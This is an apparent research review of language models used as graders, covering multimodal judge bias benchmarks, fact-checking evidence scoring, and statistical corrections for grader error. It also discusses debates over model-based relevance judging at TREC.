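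Self-preference is much stronger when a model compares two answers, but these results show it can also affect verdicts on a single answer. A written reference should reduce it, because the grader can compare the evidence with the reference instead of relying on what it learned in training. Google develops both Gemma and the Gemini models used in the two leading systems in the AVerImaTeC competition. Pombal and colleagues did not test Gemini, so their results don't show whether Gemma favours Gemini's text.

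Prompt wording can affect every kind of grading. In *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026) had the small model Qwen2.5-VL 7B rate how easily a word brings a picture to mind, on a scale from 1 to 7, with a photograph in the prompt. They tried five wordings of an instruction to disregard an irrelevant image. For words that are hard to picture, the best wording reduced the average error by 0.39 points and the worst increased it by 0.17.

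### How MM-JudgeBias works

MM-JudgeBias tests whether a grader uses all the information it receives. Most of its 1,804 samples consist of a question, an image and an answer. Lee and colleagues took the images from 29 existing datasets and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write questions that need both the image and the text. Twelve people chose the best question for each image and checked it. Three other models wrote the answers.

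Each grader scores an answer from 1 to 10, first with the original inputs and then after one of nine changes. Five of the changes remove or replace something essential, so the score should fall. *Bias-Deviation* measures how far it falls, as a share of the largest possible fall:

Bias-Deviation = average of max(0, y − ŷ) / (y − 1)

Here y is the original score and ŷ is the score after the change. The average leaves out answers that scored 1 to begin with, because their scores can't fall. The other four changes should make no difference, and *Bias-Conformity* measures how steady the score stays:

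Bias-Conformity = average of 1 − |y − ŷ| / max(y − 1, 10 − y)

The best value of both Bias-Deviation and Bias-Conformity is 1. If an answer scores 9 with its image and 7 with the image blacked out, its Bias-Deviation is (9 − 7) / (9 − 1) = 0.25. Bias-Deviation would be 1 if the score dropped to 1, and 0 if it stayed at 9 or rose. If brightening the image lowered the score from 9 to 7, Bias-Conformity would be 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

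Lee and colleagues tested 26 models, some of them both with and without a reasoning step before the score. The table shows the averages:

| Change | Should the score fall? | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Black out the image | Yes | 0.287 |
| Remove the question | Yes | 0.317 |
| Black out the image and remove the question | Yes | 0.547 |
| Swap the image for an unrelated one | Yes | 0.516 |
| Swap the question for an unrelated one | Yes | 0.976 |
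| Add a detailed caption to the question | No | 0.856 |
| Add an unrelated image to a text-only question | No | 0.905 |
| Rotate or mirror the image and change its look | No | 0.835 |
| Write keywords or the question on the image | No | 0.874 |

A grader that picked scores from 1 to 10 at random would get about 0.30 on Bias-Deviation and 0.53 on Bias-Conformity. The average for blacked-out images is therefore no better than random scoring, and the results for harmless changes are weaker than they look.

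The harmless changes may have had little effect, because most of the movement in scores could be ordinary variation between runs. Across repeated runs, the scores had an average variance of 0.8, so two scorings of the same input would differ by about one point. For an answer that starts at 9, that difference gives a Bias-Conformity of roughly 0.87. The test with rotated and mirrored images can also penalise a good grader, because a correct answer about left and right can become wrong when the picture is mirrored.

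The clearest result is that graders were much worse at detecting swaps that made an answer not fit the image than swaps that made it not fit the question. They almost always detected the latter, which they could do from the text alone.

### Large differences between models

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 were equally good at catching a swapped question, but very different when the image changed:

| Change | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
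|---|---|---|
| Swap the question | 0.982 | 1.000 |
| Swap the image | 0.955 | 0.296 |
| Black out the image | 0.912 | 0.192 |
| Black out the image and remove the question | 0.988 | 0.200 |

By these figures, swapping the image would lower Gemini's score for an answer from 9 to about 1.4, and GPT-5.1's only to about 6.6.

General ability doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI's o3, a strong reasoning model, scored only 0.337 on swapped images, the best result among the five OpenAI models, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.959. Lee and colleagues suggest that the way a company trains its models matters. A reasoning step usually helped, raising Claude Opus 4.5's overall average from 0.815 to 0.858. Size didn't reliably predict performance. The 72-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-Critic, a model built for grading, did slightly worse overall than the 7-billion version.

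In one example, Lee and colleagues replaced a financial report with a photograph of elephants. The question asked for a sum of figures from the report, and whether the sum matched the total budget. The grader identified the photograph as unrelated but treated this as unimportant, and judged only whether the answer's arithmetic was consistent. It could not check whether the figures came from the report. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives examples of a similar failure, in which models gave high scores to fluent answers that miscounted objects or got a colour wrong.

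MM-JudgeBias tests how models score answers, not how they match evidence. The AVerImaTeC grader can't easily ignore the images because it compares them in a separate step, with nothing else to judge. The MM-JudgeBias results are therefore more relevant to the unstable interleaved design and to any grader that checks a statement directly against a photograph.

Neither of the models that graded AVerImaTeC was among the 26 models tested. The closest was Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a smaller model from the same family as the grader in the dataset paper, and it scored only 0.217 on swapped images.

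### Inputs that cannot be judged

One objection is that some of these inputs have no right score. A grader given an answer, a black image and no question should refuse to score it, but the test requires a number from 1 to 10. A high score might reflect an assumption that the missing material supports the answer.

Lee and colleagues tested this objection by letting three models answer "N/A". GPT-5 mini abstained on 17.2% of all samples, Qwen3-VL 8B on 26.1% and LLaVA-Critic 7B on 6.5%. The models' overall averages fell slightly, for example from 0.612 to 0.595 for GPT-5 mini. Lee and colleagues conclude that the objection does not undermine their results.

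However, they left every abstention out of the calculation, so a model got no credit for recognising that it couldn't judge. The last column below estimates GPT-5 mini's results if each abstention counted as a perfect response:

| Change | Abstentions | Result without the option to abstain | Estimate with credit for abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black out the image and remove the question | 87.3% | 0.337 | 0.89 |
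| Remove the question | 52.0% | 0.222 | 0.61 |
| Black out the image | 8.8% | 0.111 | 0.20 |
| Swap the image | 4.0% | 0.183 | 0.25 |

The objection is largely right about the samples with no question. GPT-5 mini usually marked them as impossible to judge when it had that option, so its low original results came mostly from not having it. The objection explains much less of the results for images. GPT-5 mini still gave a score, usually a high one, to more than 90% of the answers with a black or unrelated image.

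Of the other two models, Qwen3-VL abstained on 95.6% of samples and LLaVA-Critic on 20.1% when both the question and the image were missing. When only the image was missing, they abstained on 16.1% and 4.9%. Allowing a grader to abstain is therefore useful, but it doesn't ensure that the grader will abstain when an image is missing.

### Prompts that force a check of each input

Lee and colleagues also tried two changes to the prompt. One told the model to verify the question, the image and the answer. The other made it work through a fixed procedure, in which it broke the task into criteria, inspected each input separately and then combined the results. The table shows the overall averages:

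| Grader | Original prompt | Told to check each input | Fixed procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.612 | 0.644 | 0.645 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.660 | 0.694 | 0.726 |
| LLaVA-Critic 7B | 0.647 | 0.600 | 0.653 |

The gains were larger on the image tests. With the fixed procedure, GPT-5 mini's result rose from 0.111 to 0.372 for blacked-out images and from 0.183 to 0.399 for swapped ones. But its result for swapped questions fell from 0.995 to 0.852, and its scores varied slightly more after harmless changes. The longer prompt seems to have shifted some of the model's attention from the question to the image.

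Even after these gains, GPT-5 mini did far worse than Gemini 3 Pro did with the ordinary prompt, so the choice of model matters more here than the prompt.

A third prompt described what each score from 1 to 10 should mean. It changed the overall averages by no more than 0.016, so the weak results probably don't come from different ideas of what a 7 or an 8 means.

### When an image makes a judgment worse

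Seeing the image does not always help a model judge. In an experiment on image descriptions, reported in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that some models matched people's rankings better when given a correct written description instead of the photograph.

Each description had one mistake about a person's age, gender, clothing type or clothing colour. For example, a man's yellow shirt was described as purple. Twenty-five people rated the quality of 64 items from 0 to 100. Half the items paired the faulty description with the photograph, and the other half paired it with a correct description. The models rated the same items.

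This table shows how closely the models' scores followed those of people who saw the photograph:

| Grader | What it received | Pearson's r | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Photograph | 0.599 | 0.506 |
| GPT-4o | Correct description | 0.595 | 0.667 |
| Doubao | Photograph | 0.680 | 0.544 |
| Doubao | Correct description | 0.666 | 0.745 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Correct description | 0.670 | 0.766 |

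DeepSeek-V3 had the highest rank correlation, even though it can't process images. But the description's advantage over the photograph disappears with Pearson's r, and the sample is small. If the correlations come from 32 averaged items per condition, the 95% interval for GPT-4o's ρ with the photograph is about 0.19 to 0.73.

Colour errors were one source of disagreement. People who saw the photograph gave them an average score of about 33, while GPT-4o gave them about 48. A model that misses a colour error when checking text against a photograph can easily find it by comparing two sentences.

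The result supports using a written reference, but only where the reference mentions the detail that matters. The reference descriptions in this experiment were almost identical to the faulty ones except for the mistake, which made the mistake unusually easy to find. Evidence about a news photograph rarely matches a reference so closely.

Images can also influence judgments that have nothing to do with them. In a study by Jiang and colleagues, fifty people and five multimodal models rated the same 500 words for how easily they bring a picture to mind. Besides varying the prompt, the researchers compared ratings of words shown with a blank white image and with a photograph from an online collection. The photograph should have made no difference, because the task was to rate the word itself.

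With a photograph, people's ratings rose by an average of 0.39 points on the seven-point scale, while the models' rose by 0.51 to 1.77. When annotators had judged the photograph unrelated to the word, people's ratings rose by only 0.05 points and the models' by 0.30 to 1.65. In a related test of how concrete a word is, people had rated "nature" 2.92 out of 5 on average. Qwen2.5-VL rated it 3 with a white image and 5 with a photograph.

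Rating single words is very different from checking evidence, and the models were small, with 4 to 12 billion parameters. MM-JudgeBias suggests that the effect is weaker when larger or newer models score answers. Lee and colleagues added either an unrelated picture or a blank one to text-only questions. GPT-5 mini's Bias-Conformity was 0.948 in both cases, so the picture's content made almost no difference. For Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-Critic, Bias-Conformity was less than 0.02 lower with the unrelated picture than with the blank one.

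The separate design that Cao and colleagues chose for AVerImaTeC avoids this problem, because a photograph can't influence the text comparison.

### Changes that make a picture look better

A grader may also respond to superficial features of a picture. In *Fooling the LVLM Judges* (2025), Hwang and colleagues tested whether models that grade computer-generated pictures can be misled by cosmetic changes, including brightness adjustments, beauty filters and text written on the picture. These changes do not affect whether the picture shows what the user requested, but a model may have learned to associate them with quality or relevance.

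The two similar tests in MM-JudgeBias don't show whether scores rose, because Bias-Conformity doesn't distinguish a rise from a fall. Someone who wants to inflate a score cares only about rises, so a test for manipulation should report rises and falls separately.

The AVerImaTeC grader rates similarity rather than quality, so edits that make an image look better should be less useful. A system can usually get a high similarity score by attaching the claim's own image. Text written on a picture could be more of a problem because it might lead a model to treat pictures of different events as related. Cao and colleagues' perturbation tests did not include pictures with added text.

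### Results from newer models

The models in MM-JudgeBias date from 2025 or earlier. Two studies from October 2026 include newer ones, though they use different tests.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, edited a detail in an image so that a false statement about it became true, then checked whether the grader changed its verdict. Their score is the share of verdicts that changed after this edit, minus the share that changed when they only saved the image in a different form. They also measured how often the grader spotted the false statement with the original image. Averaged over four datasets, Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest of nine models, scored 0.70 for changing its verdict and 0.87 for spotting the false statement. GPT-4o scored 0.43 and 0.65.

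Khanbayov and Kurban argue that a low score on the first measure may not mean that a grader ignores the image, because a grader that uses the image may still miss a small edit. On 22 science questions, Llama 3.2 Vision scored 0 on the first measure but spotted the false statement every time. This objection hardly applies to MM-JudgeBias, since a model is unlikely to overlook that an image is completely black or shows elephants instead of a financial report.

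Newer models can still rely too much on text. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, had 14 models decide whether an answer to a question about an image was correct. The models saw each answer alone and with a short explanation that supported it. There was no reference answer, so they had to check the image. The table shows how often some of them rejected the 96 wrong answers:

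| Grader | Answer alone | Answer with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1% | 38.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 40.6% | 30.2% |
| Average of all 14 | 42.4% | 29.7% |

Explanations also reduced the models' average rate of rejecting correct answers from 23.3% to 12.6%. The models became more likely to accept any answer, but distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as before. Persuasively written explanations did not increase acceptance more than ordinary ones. Explanations taken from a different question made all 14 models more likely to reject answers, so the effect depended on the explanation's content, not just on the extra text.

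Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna are encouraging exceptions, although GPT-5.6 Luna became more accepting on a second dataset. Gemini's increase amounts to six of only 96 wrong answers.

A grader may accept a detailed statement about a photograph without finding support for it in the picture. For example, it may accept "The photograph shows 101-year-old Rosa Camfield" because the name and age make the statement sound credible. This weakness matters for any plan to fact-check directly against the photograph instead of a written reference.

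## Auditing and correcting a grader's scores

An evaluator with an imperfect grader can change how the grader is run to reduce its errors, or have people label a sample of its verdicts and use those labels to correct the final score. Averaging several judgments is an inexpensive way to reduce random errors, but it doesn't fix errors the grader makes every time, such as rejecting sound evidence because it has no picture.

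### Reordering and repeating judgments

When a grader compares two answers, showing each pair in both orders cancels most of the advantage of coming first, but doubles the number of judgments. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, which is 1.23 times the median difference in win rate claimed in published papers.

When a grader matches evidence to a reference, evaluators can shuffle the evidence statements, or reverse the list of scores for the picture comparison, and average the results across orderings. Repeating the grading without these changes also helps, though probably only modestly on AVerImaTeC.

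### Scoring from the model's probabilities

A single run contains more information than the score it produces. Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible one. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, use these probabilities, P(s), to calculate an average:

score = sum of s × P(s) over all possible scores s

They ask for a score out of 100, rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, and convert the average back to the original scale. For pairs of answers, one version of the method adds each outcome's probabilities across both orders. Suppose the probability of winning is 0.50 for A and 0.30 for B in one order, and 0.35 for A and 0.45 for B in the other. The usual method records a tie because the two verdicts differ, but A has the higher total, 0.85 to 0.75.

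With Llama 3.1 70B as the grader, TrustJudge reduced contradictions between scores and pairwise choices from 23.3% to 14.9%. Some of that drop is automatic, because two answers with the same score count as a contradiction whenever the grader prefers one of them, and TrustJudge's averaged scores rarely tie. Breaking ties at random would remove about half of the contradictions caused by ties. Agreement with human-verified choices is a better test, and it rose only from 80.4% to 81.6%. The gain was larger for a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, which rose from 72.1% to 78.9%.

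The AVerImaTeC grader could use the model's probabilities for each similarity score when it compares pictures. Suppose the model gives a score of 7 a probability of 0.40, 8 a probability of 0.35 and 9 a probability of 0.25. The most likely score is 7 and the average is 7.85, so using either would cancel the match, because both are below the cutoff of 8. But the probability of a score of at least 8 is 0.60, and evidence recall could count the match as 0.60 instead of 0, which would make it less sensitive to the cutoff. This takes almost no extra computation with an open model such as Gemma, but the probabilities aren't available from some closed models.

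### Panels of different models

Different models may make different mistakes. If k graders have errors of the same size, and the correlation between any two graders' errors is c, averaging their scores multiplies the error variance by:

(1 + (k − 1)c) / k

Averaging the scores of three graders with independent errors reduces the error variance to a third of a single grader's. If the correlation c between any two graders' errors is 0.5, averaging three scores reduces the variance only to two-thirds, and adding more graders cannot bring it below half.

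Panels also protect against choosing the wrong grader. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the best single judge of whether a summary was faithful to its source, but one of the worst at judging whether it was complete. Panels chosen to suit each item matched human judgments more closely than fixed panels did.

Adding a second grader can also achieve the same reliability with fewer judgments than adding test items. *Ask Which, Not How Good* estimates that two graders scoring 30 items each (60 judgments) are as reliable as one grader scoring 77. One grader could not reach a slightly higher reliability target with any number of items. Changing the instructions and the scoring scale took fewer resources than adding graders or items.

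### More than one reference

Adding a second set of reference evidence lets a grader credit systems for some of the evidence the first annotators left out. Two groups annotated the same 100 AVerImaTeC claims, and about a third of the second group's question-answer pairs, or roughly one per claim, were missing from the first group's.

Suppose two references each contain three statements, with no overlap, and a system matches none of the first set and two of the second. Merging the sets gives a recall of 2/6 = 0.33, which penalises the system for not following both lines of argument. Scoring against each set separately and keeping the better result gives 2/3 = 0.67. FEVER similarly accepted any one complete set of sentences.

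Keeping the better result also makes a system more likely to pass because of false matches. If the grader misjudges 10% of statements, a system with no real matches has a 27% chance of passing the 0.3 threshold with one three-statement reference and a 47% chance with two. The extra annotation is also expensive.

### What the grader must be shown

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (October 2026), Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak tested how much a grader's accuracy depends on the material it receives. Three models checked 1,100 claims with and without the source document. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of faulty items a grader flags and the share of sound items it accepts, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The most expensive model cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but it scored far lower without the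 document than the cheapest did with it.

A human-written reference helped on one task and did harm on another. The table shows balanced accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Material the grader received | Checking news summaries | Checking answers to factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| No source or reference | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Reference only | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source only | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Source and reference | 0.618 | 0.903 |

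Each factual question had one correct answer, but a good summary can include facts that the reference summary omits. The grader often marked such facts as errors. Giving it the reference summary as well as the news article raised the share of correct sentences it wrongly flagged from 31% to 70%. Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with similar results, but only on one set of summaries.

Much of the evidence about a public claim is like a summary, because annotators can choose different facts to make the same point. An evidence grader still needs the reference to calculate recall. If it also checks whether the retrieved statements are true, the results suggest using a separate step in which the grader sees the cited web page but not the reference. That step could also catch statements that a model recalled from memory and attributed to an unrelated page.

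A grader may need only a few sentences from the source page. In a test on answers based on retrieved passages, the grader found 92.7% of errors with the full source and 90.8% with only the three source sentences closest to each statement, which made up 11% of the source. False alarms rose from 3.36 per sound answer with the full source to 3.73 with the three sentences. Numbering the sentences of the full source and requiring a citation for each complaint reduced false alarms to 2.88. Evaluating a system that submits ten statements on each of AVerImaTeC's 352 test claims would take 3,520 such checks.

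### Correcting for known error rates

If people label a sample of the grader's verdicts, an evaluator can estimate two error rates. *Sensitivity* is the share of real matches that the grader accepts, and *specificity* is the share of non-matches that it rejects. If the true share of matched statements is θ, the share that the grader accepts, p, will on average be:

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

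Solving for θ gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader accepts 40% of statements, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. The corrected share is (0.40 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.70 = 43%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the formula assumes the grader does better than random guessing.

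With these error rates, the raw share is too high when fewer than a third of statements truly match and too low when more do. Grading errors therefore make systems look more alike than they are. The correction restores the gaps between systems, but it can't change their ranking if the grader's error rates are the same for all of them.

The error rates are themselves estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include that uncertainty in the variance of the corrected share:

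variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / (sens + spec − 1)²

Here n is the number of statements the grader judged, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled non-matches and matches. The table applies the formula to the example with 1,100 statements, about as many as the AVerImaTeC test references contain:

| Human labels | 95% interval around 43% |
|---|---|
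| Error rates known exactly | 39% to 47% |
| 500 matches and 500 non-matches | 38% to 48% |
| 100 of each | 35% to 51% |
| 25 of each | 29% to 57% |

These intervals are somewhat too narrow because statements about the same claim are not independent. Bootstrapping whole claims would account for this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) similarly resamples whole papers when it corrects GPT-5.4's verdicts on whether two review comments are similar.

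The correction may not be worth making. If people labelled 200 randomly chosen statements and the evaluator ignored the grader, the interval would be 36% to 50%, slightly narrower than the corrected interval with 200 labels. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction does better than human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85, even in the most favourable case. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chatbot answers, met this condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on another test, AlpacaEval.

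*Dear Algo* (2026) argues that validation applies only to a complete setup, including the model version, prompt, scale and threshold, which limits how much work evaluators can save by reusing labels. When Cao and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with Gemma 3 27B, any error rates measured for Gemini would no longer have applied.

### When error rates differ between systems

Reusing labels across systems is also risky. Suppose two systems each truly match 50% of reference statements, but one submits only text and the grader rejects many of its correct statements for lack of a picture. The grader's specificity is 0.9 for both:

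| System | Sensitivity | Grader's raw result | Corrected with a sensitivity of 0.8 | Corrected with its own sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and pictures | 0.8 | 45% | 50% | 50% |
| Text only | 0.5 | 30% | 29% | 50% |

The shared correction widens a false gap of 15 points to 21, because it divides the gap by 0.7.

A similar error reversed a comparison in Fiedler (2026), *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, where Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's, but the raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting the grades with the same error rates for both models put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval entirely below zero. Using separate error rates for each model avoided this false certainty but gave a very wide interval, from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

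Fiedler recommends reporting J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) for each system, along with the difference in J between systems. In the example above, J is 0.7 for one system and 0.4 for the other. With 100 labelled statements per system, half of them matches, the 95% interval for the difference would be about 0.09 to 0.51. With 25 per system, the interval would include zero, so the evaluator could easily miss the difference.

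Correcting scores with shared error rates can distort a comparison even when the difference in J is small. On mathematics questions, the interval for that difference included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was actually 0.3 points ahead.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* starts from the human labels and uses the grader to adjust for an unrepresentative sample:

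θ = h + λ × (p(all) − p(sample))

Here h is the share of the labelled sample that people mark as matched, p(sample) is the share of that sample that the grader accepts, and p(all) is the share it accepts overall. Suppose people mark 45% of 200 statements as matched, while the grader accepts 41.5% of those 200 and 40% of all 1,100. The sample seems to contain a slightly higher share of matches than the full set, so with λ = 1 the estimate falls to 45 + (40 − 41.5) = 43.5%.

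A version called PPI++ chooses λ to minimise the variance of the estimate. With the error rates from the earlier example, λ would be about 0.6 and the estimate 44%. The 95% margin would be about ±5 points, compared with ±7 for the human labels alone and ±8 for the error-rate correction. If the grader is little better than chance, λ falls towards zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

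The labels must be a random sample of the same system's output, so seven systems would need 1,400 labels in this example. Fiedler shows that sharing one set of labels between systems turns the method into the error-rate correction, with the same risk of bias. Even with separate labels, the method can be inaccurate when the grader is poor. On the biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true lead of 4.8.

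The method also works for numerical scores, so evaluators could use it for average recall or for the share of claims that deserve a point.

### Whether models can replace human judges

Researchers who evaluate search engines disagree about whether they need any human labels. Many use test collections from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run since 1991. Traditionally, people decide which documents are relevant to each query.

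Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, argues that whatever creates the answer key limits the performance that can be measured. If a model wrongly marks a useful document irrelevant, a better system loses points for finding it, so a newer model could score worse than the one that wrote the key. Soboroff also argues that judging relevance and retrieving documents are the same problem, so developers with an excellent model judge would use it as their search system.

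Human answer keys also limit the performance that an evaluation can measure, as Soboroff acknowledges, but he regards human judgment as the ideal that search systems aim for. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) offers two possible replies to the circularity worry: the judge may be too expensive to use for searching, or it may have information that the search system lacks. Soboroff accepts an exception of the second kind, such as a judge that has learned from human labels for the same queries.

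Supporters of replacing human judges with models point to their agreement on system rankings. At TREC 2024, Upadhyay and colleagues compared human judgments with those of UMBRELA, a tool that uses a language model to rate relevance. Rankings of 75 systems based on the two sets of judgments had a Kendall's τ of 0.89, and the researchers concluded that UMBRELA could replace fully manual judging. *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025) cites other studies in which model judgments largely preserved comparisons between systems and were often more consistent than people's.

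Clarke and Dietz (2024) point out in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* that τ was only 0.51 among the top 20 systems. Some of that disagreement may be noise, since people had judged only 27 queries and the best systems were close together. Two groups of human judges might also have ranked these systems differently, but Clarke and Dietz do not report such a comparison.

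Clarke and Dietz's evidence on manipulation is stronger. One team deliberately used a model's relevance judgments to order its results, and came fifth under UMBRELA but 28th under human judges. Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every system used UMBRELA's labels to reorder its results. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 under UMBRELA, but only 0.68 to 0.72 under human judges. Reordering improved the systems by human standards, so UMBRELA's labels contained useful information, but they were not a fair measure of that improvement.

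These objections apply most directly to graders that work without a reference. The AVerImaTeC grader uses human-written evidence that the competing systems can't see, so a team can't use the grader in the same way to choose evidence for the test claims. The ceiling still applies to systems that find better evidence than the annotators did.

A compromise is to train a small model on some human judgments. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) describes earlier work in which classifiers trained on 64 to 256 judgments per topic agreed with people more than prompted language models did. This suits a search topic with thousands of documents to judge, but AVerImaTeC has 352 test claims, and even 64 judgments for each would require more than 22,000 labels.

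### The TREC Auto-Judge benchmark

Most tests of graders cover a single task, but *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that runs the same grader on several. Each grader receives questions and the answers, with citations, that competing systems wrote, then ranks the systems. The organisers compare this ranking with the official one, which they keep secret at first so that models can't learn it in training. They can also insert misleading passages into documents to test whether graders are easy to manipulate.

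The pilot used three tasks from TREC 2025: DRAGUN, on reports that help readers judge a news article's credibility; RAG, on long answers with citations; and RAGTIME, on reports with citations. The baseline graders were two language models and a simple program that scores word matches and length. The table shows Kendall's τ, with a version that gives more weight to the top ranks in brackets:

| Grader | DRAGUN | RAG | RAGTIME |
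|---|---|---|---|
| Word matches and length | 0.531 (0.268) | 0.264 (0.080) | 0.251 (0.055) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.395 (0.336) | 0.486 (0.212) | 0.539 (0.278) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.432 (0.362) | 0.507 (0.333) | 0.473 (0.208) |
| Llama with a citation check | – | – | 0.532 (0.359) |
| Qwen with a citation check | – | – | 0.579 (0.376) |

A τ of 0.5 means that the grader ranked about 75% of pairs of systems in the official order. The language models did much better than the simple program on RAG and RAGTIME but had a lower τ on DRAGUN, which had only 28 entries, so that difference could be due to chance. The top-weighted results were all below 0.4, which fits Clarke and Dietz's finding that graders are poor at separating the best systems.

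The official RAGTIME score combines coverage of key facts with support from the cited documents, so checking the citations should help a grader match it. Adding this check raised Qwen's τ from 0.473 to 0.579 but left Llama's almost unchanged. The RAGTIME results are weak evidence that the graders agree with people, because another Llama model, Llama 3.3 70B, helped produce the official scores.

Both baseline models are old, and newer graders may do better. According to the organisers' page, TREC Auto-Judge, the 2026 round closed to entries on 14 October, and the organisers will compare the entries with human assessments after the TREC 2026 conference. Graders in the pilot tasks score written answers, so a similar test for image-text evidence would need systems' output and human ratings from several tasks that include images.
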